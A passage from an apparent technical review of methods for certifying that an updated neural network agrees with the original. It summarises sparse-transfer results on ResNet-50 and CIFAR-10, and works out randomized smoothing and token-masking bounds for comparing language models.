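Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, reduce the computation in each run rather than the number of runs. They fine-tune only some of a network's weights and store the original network's results at each layer. To run the updated network, they calculate the effect of the changed weights and add it to the stored results. This requires running both networks on the same noisy inputs.

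The main tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The table compares updates to individual weights with updates to whole channels, which are groups of weights that a program can skip together. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the smoothed network gives the right label to every input within a distance of 0.25 of the image.

| Weights updated | Time saved, individual weights | Time saved, whole channels | Certified accuracy, individual weights | Certified accuracy, whole channels |
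|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 92.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |
| 8% | 29.1% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 57.6% |
| 64% | 1.2% | 15.8% | 61.1% | 60.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 61.2% |

A second table in the paper swaps the labels of the two kinds of update, but the paper's text supports the order given here. The savings were almost the same on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With two additions to the training method, updating 8 per cent of the weights in whole channels gave a certified accuracy of 60.6 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for a network trained directly on the task.

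In the method's linear rule, the term for the changed weights takes little computation if few weights have changed. After the first updated layer, however, each layer's input has changed too, and the term for that change generally requires multiplying by all the old weights. Li and colleagues do not explain how they handle this second term. If their program leaves it out, the certificate describes an approximation of the updated network.

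Even if the method is exact, it is poorly suited to language model updates. A LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix, and the reinforcement-learning updates that Zhu and colleagues measured changed 8 to 64 per cent of the weights, in scattered positions. For changes to individual weights, the table shows savings of 29 per cent at the lower end of that range and 1 per cent at the upper end. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

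### What a randomized certificate would mean for text

Smoothing can also bound the disagreement between two language models directly. A developer adds the same normal noise to the embeddings in both models and compares their next tokens. If the models agree on all 6,900 noisy copies of a prompt, the probability that they disagree is at most 0.1 per cent, again at 99.9 per cent confidence. The standard smoothing theorem then gives a bound of 1.8 per cent for every shift of total length up to σ. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the runs would take just over three minutes on the processor assumed earlier, compared with two weeks for one set of differential zonotopes.

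But the region would be of little use, because it would usually contain no other real text. It extends only one σ from the prompt, while a model can recognize a word through the noise only if the embeddings of other words are several σ away. Extending the region to even 2σ raises the limit on disagreement to 14 per cent.

For text, it makes more sense to hide words at random. Suppose the developer replaces each token with a blank with probability b, independently of the others. If two prompts differ in r positions, the noise hides all the differences with probability bʳ, and the models then receive the same text in both cases. If the models disagree with probability z on noisy copies of the first prompt, they disagree on noisy copies of the second with a probability of at most

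z + 1 − bʳ.

If b is 0.9 and z is 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 27 per cent for any three changed tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, that covers about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible replacements, far too many to test individually, but the models have to answer from about ten visible tokens. If b is 0.5, half the prompt is visible, but the limit for even one changed token is just over 50 per cent.

This certificate covers the worst choice of replacement tokens, whereas the sampling test for declared regions of change covers average traffic. But the certificate applies only to models that receive partly hidden prompts, and an ordinary model, which reads the full prompt, may behave quite differently. To rely on the guarantee, an operator would have to deploy the smoothed model, and voting over 1,000 noisy copies for each token would require about 1,000 times as much computation.
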